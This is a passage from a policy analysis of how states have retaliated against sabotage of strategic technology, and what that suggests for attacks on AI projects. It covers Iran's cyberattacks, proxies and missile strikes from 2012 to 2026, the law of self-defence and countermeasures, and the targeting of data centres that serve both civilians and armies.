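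### Hurting a rival's AI firms without bombing them

A state can also retaliate against a rival's AI industry through law and trade. It can stop selling chips, close off rented compute, bar the rival's companies from its market or prosecute their staff. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved simultaneously against smuggled Nvidia chips, chips that Chinese companies rent outside China, and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. It depicts the American lead growing as a result, from between three and six months to nine months.

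None of these measures was retaliation for sabotage, but their estimated effect is as large as many acts of sabotage could achieve. If the estimate is roughly right, the United States could respond to an attack with similar restrictions and set back a Chinese AI project by months without killing anyone. It could also lift the restrictions if China stopped, whereas bombing a data centre can't be undone. However, such measures are slow, and the public may not accept a licensing rule as a sufficient response after seeing a building burn.

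Trade restrictions also become less effective the more a state uses them. Russia was already under heavy sanctions in October 2026, so the threat of more would probably have meant little to it. The United States has used some of its strongest measures against China without having been sabotaged, as far as anyone knows, so it has fewer left to add if it is. Restrictions also encourage the rival to build its own supply, as Huawei's growing importance to Chinese AI shows. China has less control over the advanced chips that American companies need, so it would have fewer ways to reply in kind through trade if it were attacked.

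## Replying by cyberattack and through proxies

A state that can't reach its attacker's AI firms with missiles or trade rules can still use hackers, or armed groups that it doesn't openly command. Iran has used both since the discovery of Stuxnet. It has the longest record of any state of responding this way to attacks on a strategic technology, although the evidence about who ordered each attack is often weak.

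### The American banks and Saudi Aramco

From about December 2011, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with so much traffic that customers could not log in. The attacks were sporadic until September 2012, then almost weekly until about May 2013. According to the indictment announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, they hit 46 companies on more than 176 days. Hundreds of thousands of customers lost access to their accounts, but the attackers took no account data.

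Prosecutors put the banks' costs at tens of millions of dollars. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018) gives that figure in one chapter and hundreds of millions in another, so the true cost could be ten times higher.

On 15 August 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company, and left a picture of a burning American flag on them. The Hill's *Snowden file* puts the number of wiped computers at over 30,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* reports that RasGas, a Qatari gas company, was also offline within two weeks.

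The seven men the United States charged over the bank attacks worked for two private Iranian companies. Prosecutors say the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, sponsored both. One of the men allegedly earned credit towards his compulsory military service for his hacking. According to The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*, Iran's foreign ministry replied that Washington had produced no documentary evidence. No court has tested the charges.

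### What the leaked memo shows about the motive

The best evidence that Iran was retaliating comes from a secret April 2013 memo that the US National Security Agency (NSA) prepared for a meeting with its British counterpart, GCHQ. Edward Snowden leaked the memo, and The Intercept made it public in *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015). In the memo, titled *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, NSA analysts wrote that intercepted communications showed the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. They added that senior Iranian officials were aware of the attacks.

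This wording leaves open whether officials ordered the attacks or were only aware of them. "Western activities" could mean Stuxnet, the killing of nuclear scientists, or the sanctions that Western governments had imposed over the nuclear programme. Sanctions would explain the choice of target well, because in 2012 they were cutting Iran's banks off from the world's payment system. The hackers, however, who called themselves the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters, said publicly that they were protesting against an online video that insulted the Prophet Muhammad.

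The memo is weaker evidence that the Aramco attack was retaliation. It says that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry in April 2012 and had shown a clear ability to learn from others, but it never calls the Aramco attack retaliation. Later accounts, including one from the Council on Foreign Relations, use the memo to describe both attacks as retaliation, which is more than it says.

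There is still a good case that the attack on Iran's oil industry led to the one on Aramco. In April 2012 a program called Wiper, reportedly used by Israel, destroyed data at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company. Shamoon also destroyed stored data, and Anderson and Sadjadpour report that analysts thought Wiper had probably inspired it. On this view, Iran responded by attacking the oil industry of an American ally that was easier to hurt than the United States or Israel.

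Dark Reading's *Organizations in Saudi Arabia Reportedly Hit in Destructive New Shamoon Attacks* reports that some experts instead saw a commercial motive. They thought Iran wanted to discourage Saudi Arabia from pumping more oil to replace what sanctions had taken off the market. Iran could have had both motives, but either explanation assumes that the Iranian state was responsible. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Shamoon (2012)* notes that American intelligence officials believed this but offered no specific evidence. Anderson and Sadjadpour think the attack was simple enough for one person to have carried out without a sponsor.

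Whatever Iran's motive was, the NSA analysts' remark about learning should worry anyone planning sabotage, because malicious software, unlike a bomb, may leave the victim with a working example to study.

### The bombs of 2012

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists, and Iran blamed Israel and the United States. On 13 February 2012, about a month after the last killing, a bomb wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat in New Delhi. The same day, a driver for the Israeli embassy in Georgia found a bomb on his car. The next day, explosives went off by accident in a house that Iranians had rented in Bangkok, and Thai officials said the occupants had been planning to attack Israeli diplomats.

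Anderson and Sadjadpour describe these plots as apparent retaliation for the killing of the scientists. The New Delhi attack closely resembled the killings in Tehran. Iran denied involvement.

The deadliest attack was a bus bombing at the airport in Burgas, Bulgaria, on 18 July 2012. It killed five Israeli tourists, their Bulgarian driver and the man carrying the bomb. Israel's prime minister blamed Iran within hours. Bulgarian investigators later pointed to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran funds and arms, and in 2020 a Bulgarian court convicted two men in absentia of helping the bomber. Iran and Hezbollah both denied responsibility. The verdict did not settle whether anyone in Tehran had approved the attack.

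Hezbollah had its own motive, having promised revenge since a bomb killed its commander Imad Mughniyeh in Damascus on 12 February 2008. The bombs in India and Georgia appeared one day after the fourth anniversary of his death. One campaign could have served as revenge for both Iran and Hezbollah. This uncertainty about motive seriously weakens deterrence, because an Israeli official could not tell which Israeli action had led to the deaths at Burgas, and therefore which one to stop.

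### Which allies fought in 2025 and 2026

Iran spent decades arming groups that could hit Israel and American forces if either attacked it. When Israel attacked in June 2025, most of these groups stayed out. Hezbollah, which Israel had badly weakened the year before, did not fire, and the militias in Iraq mostly did not either. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, launched a few missiles at Israel.

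In the 2026 war, by contrast, Hezbollah began firing at Israel within days of the first strikes and Iraqi militias attacked American bases, though the Houthis held back at first. Hezbollah was hardly stronger than in 2025, so its strength alone can't explain why it acted differently. An armed group therefore seems to decide each time whether its sponsor's war is worth joining. Russia and China, Iran's most powerful friends, did not fight for it in either war.

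### What the hackers claimed and what they did

Hackers were more dependable than militias, at least in the number of incidents. The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of 'intensifying' cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026) reports that Israel's cyber chief, Yossi Karadi, counted about 1,600 hostile incidents in June 2025 and 4,800 since the start of the 2026 war. If the second figure covers the four months up to his interview, it averages about 1,200 a month, fewer than in June 2025, although headlines called it a surge. Neither figure measures damage. The Express Tribune's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026) reports that Karadi said Israel could handle the groups but had to take them seriously.

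The best-known group calls itself Handala. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, has high confidence that it is a front for Iran's intelligence ministry. On 11 March 2026, Handala wiped devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, and said this was revenge for an attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

The table compares what the hackers claimed with what others could confirm. Handala's figures for Stryker come from Medical Device Network, and the confirmed effects come from Cybersecurity Dive and Paubox. Hackread's *Handala Claims Israeli Radar Hack, But Evidence Shows Phone Admin Panel* (2026) covers the radar claim, and SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* covers the California claim.

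| Date (2026) | Target | What Handala claimed | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Stryker | Over 200,000 systems wiped and 50 terabytes of data stolen | Thousands of devices wiped; ordering, manufacturing and shipping interrupted; a material loss in first-quarter earnings; no sign of stolen data |
| 7 June | Israeli military radar | Signals disrupted across the network | Access to a control panel for telephones |
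| June | California Water Service | The ability to cut off water | Access to billing data and a positioning system for field crews; no known effect on the water supply |

Handala announced its radar attack on the day that Israel and Iran broke a two-month ceasefire with missile strikes, when people could mistake a false claim for part of the fighting. The claims about the attack on Stryker were exaggerated, but the company did suffer a real loss. Some orders from Britain's National Health Service were affected, though Stryker has since recovered fully. SentinelOne treats the public boast as part of the attack because it frightens customers and staff before the victim knows how much it has lost.

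The widest campaign hit American water systems from late July. It affected at least 12 states and 100 municipalities, according to *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected ties to the Revolutionary Guards, said it was responding to attacks on Iranian infrastructure and on Minab, and warning the United States to back down. Utilities quickly switched to manual control and backup supplies, which prevented flooding and water contamination.

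American officials were slow to blame Iran in public. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, found that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without direct evidence. Three weeks later, Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, still described Iran-linked groups as suspects. President Trump instead blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota. The CSIS commentary suggests he may have done this deliberately to keep negotiations with Iran going. If so, deniability helped the United States avoid escalation as much as it protected the attacker.

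### The bargain with a proxy

Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), which *Projecting Power* (2020) reviews, distinguishes three relationships between a state and the hackers who serve it. Under delegation the state gives the orders and keeps close control, as with a contractor. Under orchestration it supports people who share its aims and leaves them to choose many of their own targets. Sanctioning means that it merely tolerates hackers whom it could stop. (The word has nothing to do with economic sanctions here.)

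Iran's hacking groups don't all fit one type. Anderson and Sadjadpour describe small teams of contractors at arm's length from the state. CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism* emphasises Iran's deliberate effort to deputise such groups, whereas DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a loose mix of collectives with shared enemies. These accounts differ partly because they cover different hackers. Handala appears to be a branch of the state operating under another name, but many smaller groups may receive no instructions from the state.

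A state that sponsors hackers or other proxies can more easily deny its role and hit distant targets. Good Authority points out that hacking turned North Korea's dispute with the United States into a global one before its long-range missiles did. A sponsor can also use people it could not recruit as soldiers or civil servants.

Borghard and Lonergan's *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016) describes two dangers for a state that uses proxies. The first, called the Promethean dilemma, is that the proxy may use the tools it receives against the state that supplied them. The second is accidental escalation, which happens when a proxy with more extreme aims than its sponsor goes beyond its instructions.

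The case of one man charged over the bank attacks shows how that could happen. According to the indictment, he repeatedly got into the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, between 28 August and 18 September 2013. He could normally have operated the dam's gate from Iran, but workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance. Iran had just elected a president who promised to settle the nuclear dispute, and it signed an interim agreement that November. A flood in Rye could have wrecked the nuclear talks. Nothing in the charges shows that anyone in Tehran asked him to enter the dam's system.

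War makes it harder for a government to control cyberattacks carried out on its behalf. The CSIS commentary argues that Iran's leaders may not have ordered the attacks on American water systems, because the war had damaged their communications and divided the government. Middle-ranking officers might have acted alone, or one faction might have wanted to spoil the negotiations. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), also published by CSIS, describes the campaign as months in the making. Both accounts can be true, since hackers can prepare for months and still choose the day of the attack without seeking approval. The commentary itself dates some of the hackers' access to January 2025.

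Truces are difficult for a state with many proxies, because any one group can break them. Suppose a state has ten groups, and each has a 5 per cent chance every month of attacking against orders. The chance that at least one attacks during a two-month truce is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). With three groups, it is about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented and real groups influence one another, but a government that wants to be able to stop its attacks should keep the number of its proxies small.

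Deniability also weakens deterrence, which requires the enemy to know who struck and why. Iranian hackers try to get around this by stating a grievance while the government denies involvement, but the enemy may not believe either statement. When the hackers announced the bank attacks, they complained about a video. American officials apparently learned of the nuclear motive from intercepted messages.

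A false name also does not protect the people behind it for long. In March 2026, the US Justice Department seized four web addresses that Handala and related groups had used, though SentinelOne reports that the groups soon set up new ones. In June, Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026) reported the death of Handala's leader. Miller-Osborn has only low to moderate confidence in that report because it rests on a single Telegram statement and reports that no primary source has corroborated.

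### Whether these replies deterred anyone

Iran's cyberattacks do not seem to have stopped attacks on Iran. Its officials reported more sabotage of their networks later in 2012, after the attacks on Aramco and the banks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Iranian and American governments both seem to have concluded that cyber weapons were too cheap not to use. Attacks between the two countries declined after the nuclear agreement of 2015, which suggests that temporarily settling the underlying dispute reduced them. Better defences also helped, and by July 2013 a new wave of attacks on American banks had little visible effect.

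There is slightly better evidence that the bombings deterred further attacks. After January 2012, nobody is known to have assassinated another Iranian nuclear scientist until November 2020. But the plots against diplomats had mostly failed, and the United States wanted nothing to upset its negotiations with Iran, so fear of another bombing like the one in Burgas was probably not the main reason for the pause. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025.

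Hezbollah's rockets may have been the only proxy threat that deterred an attack. Israel talked about bombing Iran's nuclear sites for more than a decade before doing so, about seven months after a ceasefire that left Hezbollah much weaker. Iran had also lost much of its air defence in October 2024, so the timing is only suggestive. If the rockets did deter Israel, it was because Israelis could see them and knew whose they were, neither of which is true of anonymous hackers.

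### What would carry over to an attack on an AI project

An attacked state would probably aim its hackers at easier targets than the rival's best AI laboratory. Iran could not do much harm to well-defended American networks, so it attacked banks, a Saudi oil company and small-town water systems. A government that sabotages an AI project should expect retaliation against organisations that have nothing to do with AI and do not know they are in danger.

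Companies may also become targets because of what their owners say. Iranian hackers broke into the Las Vegas Sands casino company in 2014 after its owner, Sheldon Adelson, called for military force against Iran. An AI executive who publicly urges the sabotage of a foreign project could provoke a similar attack on his own company. If saboteurs killed researchers, the 2012 plots suggest that the targeted state might try to kill people in response.

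A state can reply by cyberattack faster if it already has access to its target's networks. SentinelOne describes Iranian hackers who were inside the networks of an American bank and an airport in early February 2026, before the first strikes of the war, though possibly only to spy. American agencies have already found Chinese hackers in US infrastructure, so China could presumably also reply quickly. Capable AI may help any state reply faster. SentinelOne thinks Handala probably had AI help with at least one of its destructive programs, but says that AI has so far made Iran's hackers faster without giving them new kinds of missions.

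The United States and China could deny attacks on each other much less plausibly than Iran's hackers could deny theirs in 2012. If someone ruined a Chinese training run and hackers disabled American hospitals' computers a week later, Washington would suspect Beijing whatever name the hackers used. Washington could therefore blame Beijing for an attack that a criminal gang or a third country carried out that same week.

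Early signs of a proxy reply include a new or long-silent group claiming an attack, citing the sabotage as its reason, and getting prominent coverage in state media while officials deny any connection. Attacks that continue after the sponsor has agreed to a truce are more worrying, because the sponsor has either lied or lost control of the group. A shift from cyberattacks to physically threatening or attacking people is worse still. Recorded Future (2026) reports that the Handala name, once a label for hackers, now also appears on physical threats and on claims of attacks inside Israel.

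## Replying openly with military force, and what the law allows

A government that retaliates by firing missiles from its own territory makes its response visible to everyone but gives up the deniability that hackers and proxies offer. Iran did this in April 2024, October 2024 and twice in June 2025. Only the 2025 strikes responded to attacks on a strategic technology programme; the 2024 strikes were revenge for people Israel had killed.

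Iran had used missiles this way before, but on a smaller scale. *Iran's Missile Attack Against Israel* (Krzyzaniak, 2024) lists eight Iranian missile or drone attacks from 2017 to January 2024, none of them on Israel. Iran described seven of them as retaliation and used about 15 missiles or fewer in each. It denied carrying out the eighth, on Saudi oil facilities.

### Iran's open replies in 2024 and 2025

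The totals for the twelve-day war in this table are Israeli estimates.

| Reply | Trigger | What Iran fired | Warning | Reported harm | How the round ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 April 2024 | Israeli strike on a consulate in Damascus killed seven officers, three of them generals | About 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles, about 120 ballistic missiles | 72 hours, according to Iran; the US denies it | Minor damage at air bases; a girl critically injured | Small Israeli strike on 19 April, which Iran ignored |
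| 1 October 2024 | Killings of the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah and of an Iranian general | About 180 ballistic missiles | Little or none | Damage at Nevatim air base; one Palestinian killed | Israel bombed Iran on 26 October; Iran put off its reply |
| 13–24 June 2025 (the twelve-day war) | Israeli bombing of nuclear sites, commanders and scientists | Over 500 ballistic missiles, about 1,000 drones | None | About 30 people killed in Israel | Ceasefire |
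| 23 June 2025 (Al Udeid) | American bombing of three nuclear sites | 14 missiles, according to Iran | Advance notice to Qatar and the US | No casualties, slight damage | Ceasefire announced within hours |

It is hard to tell how much damage Iran wanted to do in April 2024. Turkish, Jordanian and Iraqi officials said it had given notice days ahead, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran’s advance notice possibly mitigated escalation risks* (2024). Even without notice, the defenders had time to prepare, because the drones needed about seven hours to reach Israel. But Krzyzaniak points out that Iran apparently timed its launches so that the drones and both kinds of missile would arrive together, possibly to overwhelm air defences. The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Unprecedented Attack on Israel* quotes the commander of the Revolutionary Guards saying that Iran had limited the operation to the bases Israel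 used for the Damascus strike, and an American ambassador saying that Iran had meant to cause significant damage and death. The slight damage is therefore better evidence of Israel's defences than of Iran's restraint.

Iran and Israel both made it easier to stop fighting. During the attack, Iran told the United States that it planned nothing further. The War Zone's *Iran’s Retaliatory Strikes Have Begun (Updated)* reports that Iran's mission to the United Nations declared that the matter "can be deemed concluded". Israel responded five days later with a small strike, which it did not claim. Iranian officials blamed "infiltrators" with small drones, and one told Reuters that Iran had no plans to retaliate.

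In October Iran fired only fast ballistic missiles, more of them recent models, with little or no notice, according to Iran Watch's *Iran’s Second Missile Attack on Israel*. OPB's *Satellite images show dozens of Iranian missiles struck near Israeli air base* (2024) reports that researchers using satellite images found more than 30 impact points at Nevatim, along with damaged hangars and a cratered runway. Iran's foreign minister again said that the action was over unless Israel retaliated, but this time the statement did not prevent a damaging Israeli response, which RUSI's *Iran’s Missile Attack is a Challenge Israel Can’t Ignore* had predicted. Announcing that a reply is finished seems to help only when the other side can treat the damage as trivial.

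### Two replies to attacks on the same programme

In June 2025 Iran responded very differently to two attackers. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. Iran fired at Israeli cities the same day and kept firing until the ceasefire. One missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute of Science, which some observers took as revenge for Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran made little attempt to match any particular Israeli strike, since Israel was still attacking.

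The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June and then stopped. Iran replied the next day by firing missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Iran said it fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid* gives that number as 14, but Qatari officials put it at about 19 missiles, according to Gulf News' *Al Udeid strike*. The Americans had already moved most of their aircraft from the base. Axios' *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar* (2025) reports that Iran's Supreme National Security Council stressed that the base was far from residential areas and that the attack posed no threat to Qatar.

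President Trump called the response "very weak", thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. Kenneth McKenzie, a retired general who had commanded American forces in the region, thought Iran had done "the absolute minimum" that would satisfy its need to respond. His predecessor, Joseph Votel, thought American leaders had expected some reply and hoped for one they could easily defeat.

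Iran replied differently to the United States and Israel for at least two plausible reasons. It may have feared the United States more, and the American attack was already over. A state can simply match an attack that has finished, but during a continuing campaign it also has to make the attacker stop.

### How a government sizes its reply

A government that retaliates can try to match the insult, the damage or the number of weapons used against it. Iran tried to match the insult in April 2024, when it openly attacked Israel itself for the first time after Israel struck an Iranian diplomatic building. At Al Udeid, Iran fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. The public could easily understand that comparison, but it had little to do with the harm done. The American bombs weighed more than 13 tonnes each, while the Iranian missiles carried warheads of less than a tonne.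 Iran also did not count more than two dozen cruise missiles that an American submarine had fired at Isfahan.

Iran did not match the damage in any of these rounds. Matching it in June 2025 would have meant destroying something as valuable to the United States as an enrichment plant was to Iran, and the United States would probably have responded by bombing Iran again. A state that has lost a large AI data centre would face the same difficulty. Firing the same number of missiles as the attacker, or hitting the same type of building, would be safer than destroying something equally valuable.

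Even a small reply can kill people by accident. In April 2024 about nine of the 120 ballistic missiles, or 7.5 per cent, got through. If each of the 14 missiles fired at Al Udeid had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one would land was about 66 per cent (1 − 0.925¹⁴). At the October rate, when at least 30 of 180 missiles hit one air base or its surroundings, the probability would have been about 92 per cent. The Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile did hit Al Udeid. The evacuation therefore probably did at least as much as the interceptors to prevent deaths.

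Iran's reply to the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 shows another way a limited strike can go wrong. Iran fired about 15 missiles at bases in Iraq, and Trump took this as a sign of restraint, although more than 100 American soldiers suffered brain injuries. Hours later, Iranian air defences, on alert for an American response, shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

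Iran's replies in April 2024 and at Al Udeid each ended a round of fighting but did not make Iran safe from later attacks. After the first, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards announced "a new equation" in which Iran would answer every Israeli attack. Israel bombed Iran again that October and the following June. The truce after Al Udeid lasted eight months, until the larger war of February 2026. In 2024 Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group warned that Iran's first attack could expose the limits of its weapons and push it towards building a nuclear weapon. An attacked state should consider what its reply will reveal, because a failed missile attack can make it look weaker than not replying would.

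Signs that a government wants to stop after one reply include giving private notice through a third country, striking an evacuated target and publicly claiming to have matched the original attack. Heavier or faster weapons, less notice and strikes on cities suggest that it is no longer trying to give the other side a way to back down. The attacker's behaviour matters as much, because even a carefully chosen target won't end the exchange if the attacker is still bombing.

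### When a state may use force in self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Arming rebels in another country, for instance, may be an illegal use of force without giving that country a right to strike back.

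Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, reviewed governments' published positions on cyberattacks. Most governments that address the issue accept the court's distinction and judge an attack by its scale and effects, so a cyberattack that does the kind of damage a bomb would do can be an armed attack, and the victim may respond with military force. The United States holds that every illegal use of force is an armed attack, a view Schmitt and Pakkam call an outlier. If an American AI project were sabotaged, Washington might therefore claim a right of self-defence that most other governments would not recognise.

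A state that passes this threshold must also meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, explains that force is necessary only if nothing milder would stop the attack. The state must know who attacked it, and may strike only military targets connected with the attack. Proportionality limits the total force to what the state needs to halt or repel the attack, or perhaps to prevent an imminent one. It doesn't require the reply to resemble the attack.

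Iran's claim to have matched 14 bombs with 14 missiles was politically useful but did not meet the legal test. Iran might have been entitled to use more force if more American bombers had been on their way, or none if the attack was over. Its argument in April 2024 had a similar weakness. Iran cited Article 51, but it fired 12 days after the Damascus strike and its officials spoke of retaliation. Its case would have been stronger if it had shown that more Israeli attacks were coming and that its missiles could help prevent them.

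### What a state may do below that threshold

Most sabotage falls short of an armed attack. The victim can always respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips that no treaty obliges it to sell. It can also take countermeasures, which would normally be illegal but are allowed because the other state broke the law first. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that the term "countermeasures" gradually replaced "reprisals".

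Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a countermeasure must target the responsible state and aim to make it stop or repair the harm. It must be proportionate to the injury, involve no force and be reversible as far as possible. Before acting, the victim should normally give notice and demand that the wrong stop, though it may skip the notice when its rights need urgent protection. Disrupting the servers used to run a sabotage campaign could qualify, but wiping an unrelated bank's computers to punish the same government would not.

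A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country has itself broken the law, even if the mistake was honest. The requirement to give notice also makes it harder to reply by cyberattack, because a warned opponent can block the access the attack needs. Estonia has said that allies may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France has said they may not.

### Three attacks on an AI project

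A victim state's legal case is weakest when the attack corrupts its training data. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, argue in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that corrupting such data would probably not be a use of force, and that a carefully designed operation might break no international rule. If they are right, the victim of such an operation could not take countermeasures and would have to rely on retorsion. They were considering what the United States might lawfully do to China's data, but the same reasoning would apply to Chinese operations against American data.

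Their main exception is prohibited intervention, coercing a state over something it is entitled to decide for itself. Sabotage under MAIM is meant to make a rival give up a project, so it looks more like coercion than sabotage that only delays a project does. The victim's case would also be stronger if the corrupted model later caused deaths that the saboteur could have foreseen. Samuel White, writing in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), calls this delay between the act and the harm a gap in the law, because the law of war doesn't apply retroactively to what a state did in peacetime.

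A cyberattack that disables a data centre is the hardest of the three to classify. Singapore says a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure could be an armed attack, while France excludes attacks whose effects are limited or reversible. The Netherlands notes that there is no international consensus on attacks that cause very serious harm but no deaths or physical damage. Under most of these positions, a data centre that runs hospitals or payments gives its owner a stronger claim than one that only trains AI models. The second may matter more in an AI race, but these rules were not written to address losing the lead to a rival.

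France, Singapore and NATO all accept that a series of smaller cyberattacks from one source can add up to an armed attack. A government could therefore claim self-defence after the same attacker disables a third data centre, even if neither of the first two attacks justified that claim alone.

A claim of self-defence could still fail if the victim identifies the attacker too late. *Scenario 03*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, describes an imagined attack on a power grid in which the victim identifies the source only after dealing with the disruption, when force is no longer necessary to repel the attack. A government would be in the same position if its AI project quickly restored its data centre but finding the culprit took months. The government could still seek compensation and take countermeasures to obtain it.

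The clearest case is a data centre bombed by another state's forces, since hardly any government would deny that a large, deliberate strike is an armed attack. The attacker would struggle to claim self-defence, because a rival's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, according to Corn and Jensen. The victim would still have to show that force was necessary to stop further strikes. If it was, the most defensible targets would be the launchers, airfields or command posts used in the attack. The attacker's own AI data centre would be a lawful target only if it served the attacker's forces and had some connection with the attack. Bombing that data centre may look fairer to the public than striking an air base, but it may be harder to justify in law.

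### Data centres that serve both civilians and armies

Once a war has begun, separate rules govern what each side may attack, and they apply equally to the side that started it. The question of what these rules allow became urgent after Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of at least 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October.

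Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the usual two-part test. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. The particular data centre has to serve military operations or be about to do so. It is not enough that the company has a contract with an army, or that the data centre once trained a model that soldiers now use.

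An attacker has to establish that a building is a military target before striking it, and the prevailing view is that it must treat the building as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said the purpose of the Amazon strikes was to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military. Finding out what a building is used for is not a lawful reason to bomb it. Nobody has shown publicly whether any army was using the sites. If no army was using them or about to, the strikes were illegal.

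Governments disagree about how the law treats sites that armies and civilians share. Suppose an army uses one of a data centre's ten halls and civilians use the rest. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military target if an attacker can't hit the army's hall without damaging the others, and that the attacker need not count the loss of the nine civilian halls. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that loss against the military advantage and reduce it where feasible. Under both views, the attacker must count people killed or hurt, including those who die because a hospital loses its systems, but not inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working.

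SMEX, a digital rights organisation working on the Middle East and North Africa, argues that data centres should not be considered lawful targets at all. Yet it also urges governments and companies to separate civilian from military work so that data centres do not become lawful targets, which nearly concedes that military use can make them so. Its stronger argument is that attacks on data centres currently probably do far more civilian damage than they bring military benefit.

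In July 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute found that states also disagree over whether the law protects essential civilian data as an object in its own right (UNIDIR, 2026). If it does not, a wartime attacker that erases a hospital's records or an AI company's model weights without damaging a machine may not have to count the erased data as a loss.

State-backed AI projects will have an especially hard time keeping their civilian protection in wartime. A government that pays for advanced AI partly to strengthen its military will want the military to use it, and the data centres that run the AI for military use can then become lawful targets. The government could put military work in separate buildings, as Amazon does with the self-contained data centres it supplies to the Pentagon. But that would mean dividing its chips between sites, which it may be unwilling to do while racing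 to develop advanced AI.

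## Striking undefended targets in other regions and sectors

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Neither the UAE nor Amazon had bombed Iran, but both were within reach and easier to hurt than the United States. This is horizontal escalation, in which the attacked state harms third parties in the hope that they will press the original attacker to stop.

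### Why a state would widen a conflict

Iran could not defeat the American air force or do much damage to the American mainland, but its drones could reach airports, ports and office parks in several countries friendly to Washington. Hitting these targets took little skill or money, and the leaders of those countries could appeal directly to the White House, where Iran's leaders had little influence.

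Stronger states have also favoured this approach. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration doubted that it could get enough forces to the Persian Gulf region to stop a Soviet invasion. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, proposed threatening the Soviet Union in other places that mattered to Moscow about as much as whatever it was attacking.

Joshua Epstein, an American defence analyst, criticised this strategy in *Horizontal Escalation: Sour Notes of a Recurrent Theme* (1983). His main objection was that no suitable target existed. Cuba was worth much less to Moscow than control of the Gulf, so losing Cuba would not make the Soviets withdraw. Eastern Europe was worth enough, but attacking it could start a world war. Epstein also argued that forces sent to a second front are unavailable for the first, and that the enemy can widen the war too.

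The political scientist Samuel Huntington defended one version of the idea at about the same time. He wanted NATO to threaten to invade Eastern Europe if West Germany was invaded, because Soviet leaders valued their hold on Eastern Europe so highly. The danger that worried Epstein would then help deter them.

A weaker state can answer differently, by saying that it isn't trading one prize for another. Iran needed to cause enough trouble for enough of Washington's partners to make the war seem not worth fighting, so no single building in the Gulf had to be worth a war to Washington. Drones are also cheap, so opening a second front takes less from the first than it did when it meant moving army divisions. But Epstein's last objection applies more strongly to a weak state than to a superpower, because a weak state's enemy has far more means of widening the war.

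### The 2026 Iran war

The American and Israeli strikes that opened the war on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In 2024 and June 2025, Iran had replied to attacks with carefully sized missile strikes. This time it instead fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel through which ships carry the Gulf's oil.

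A ceasefire broke down in early June after about two months. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but it collapsed within days. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts between February and August, and each produced only a pause. Since then the two sides have fought mainly over shipping, with the United States blockading Iranian ports and Iran attacking vessels in and around the Strait of Hormuz.

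### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

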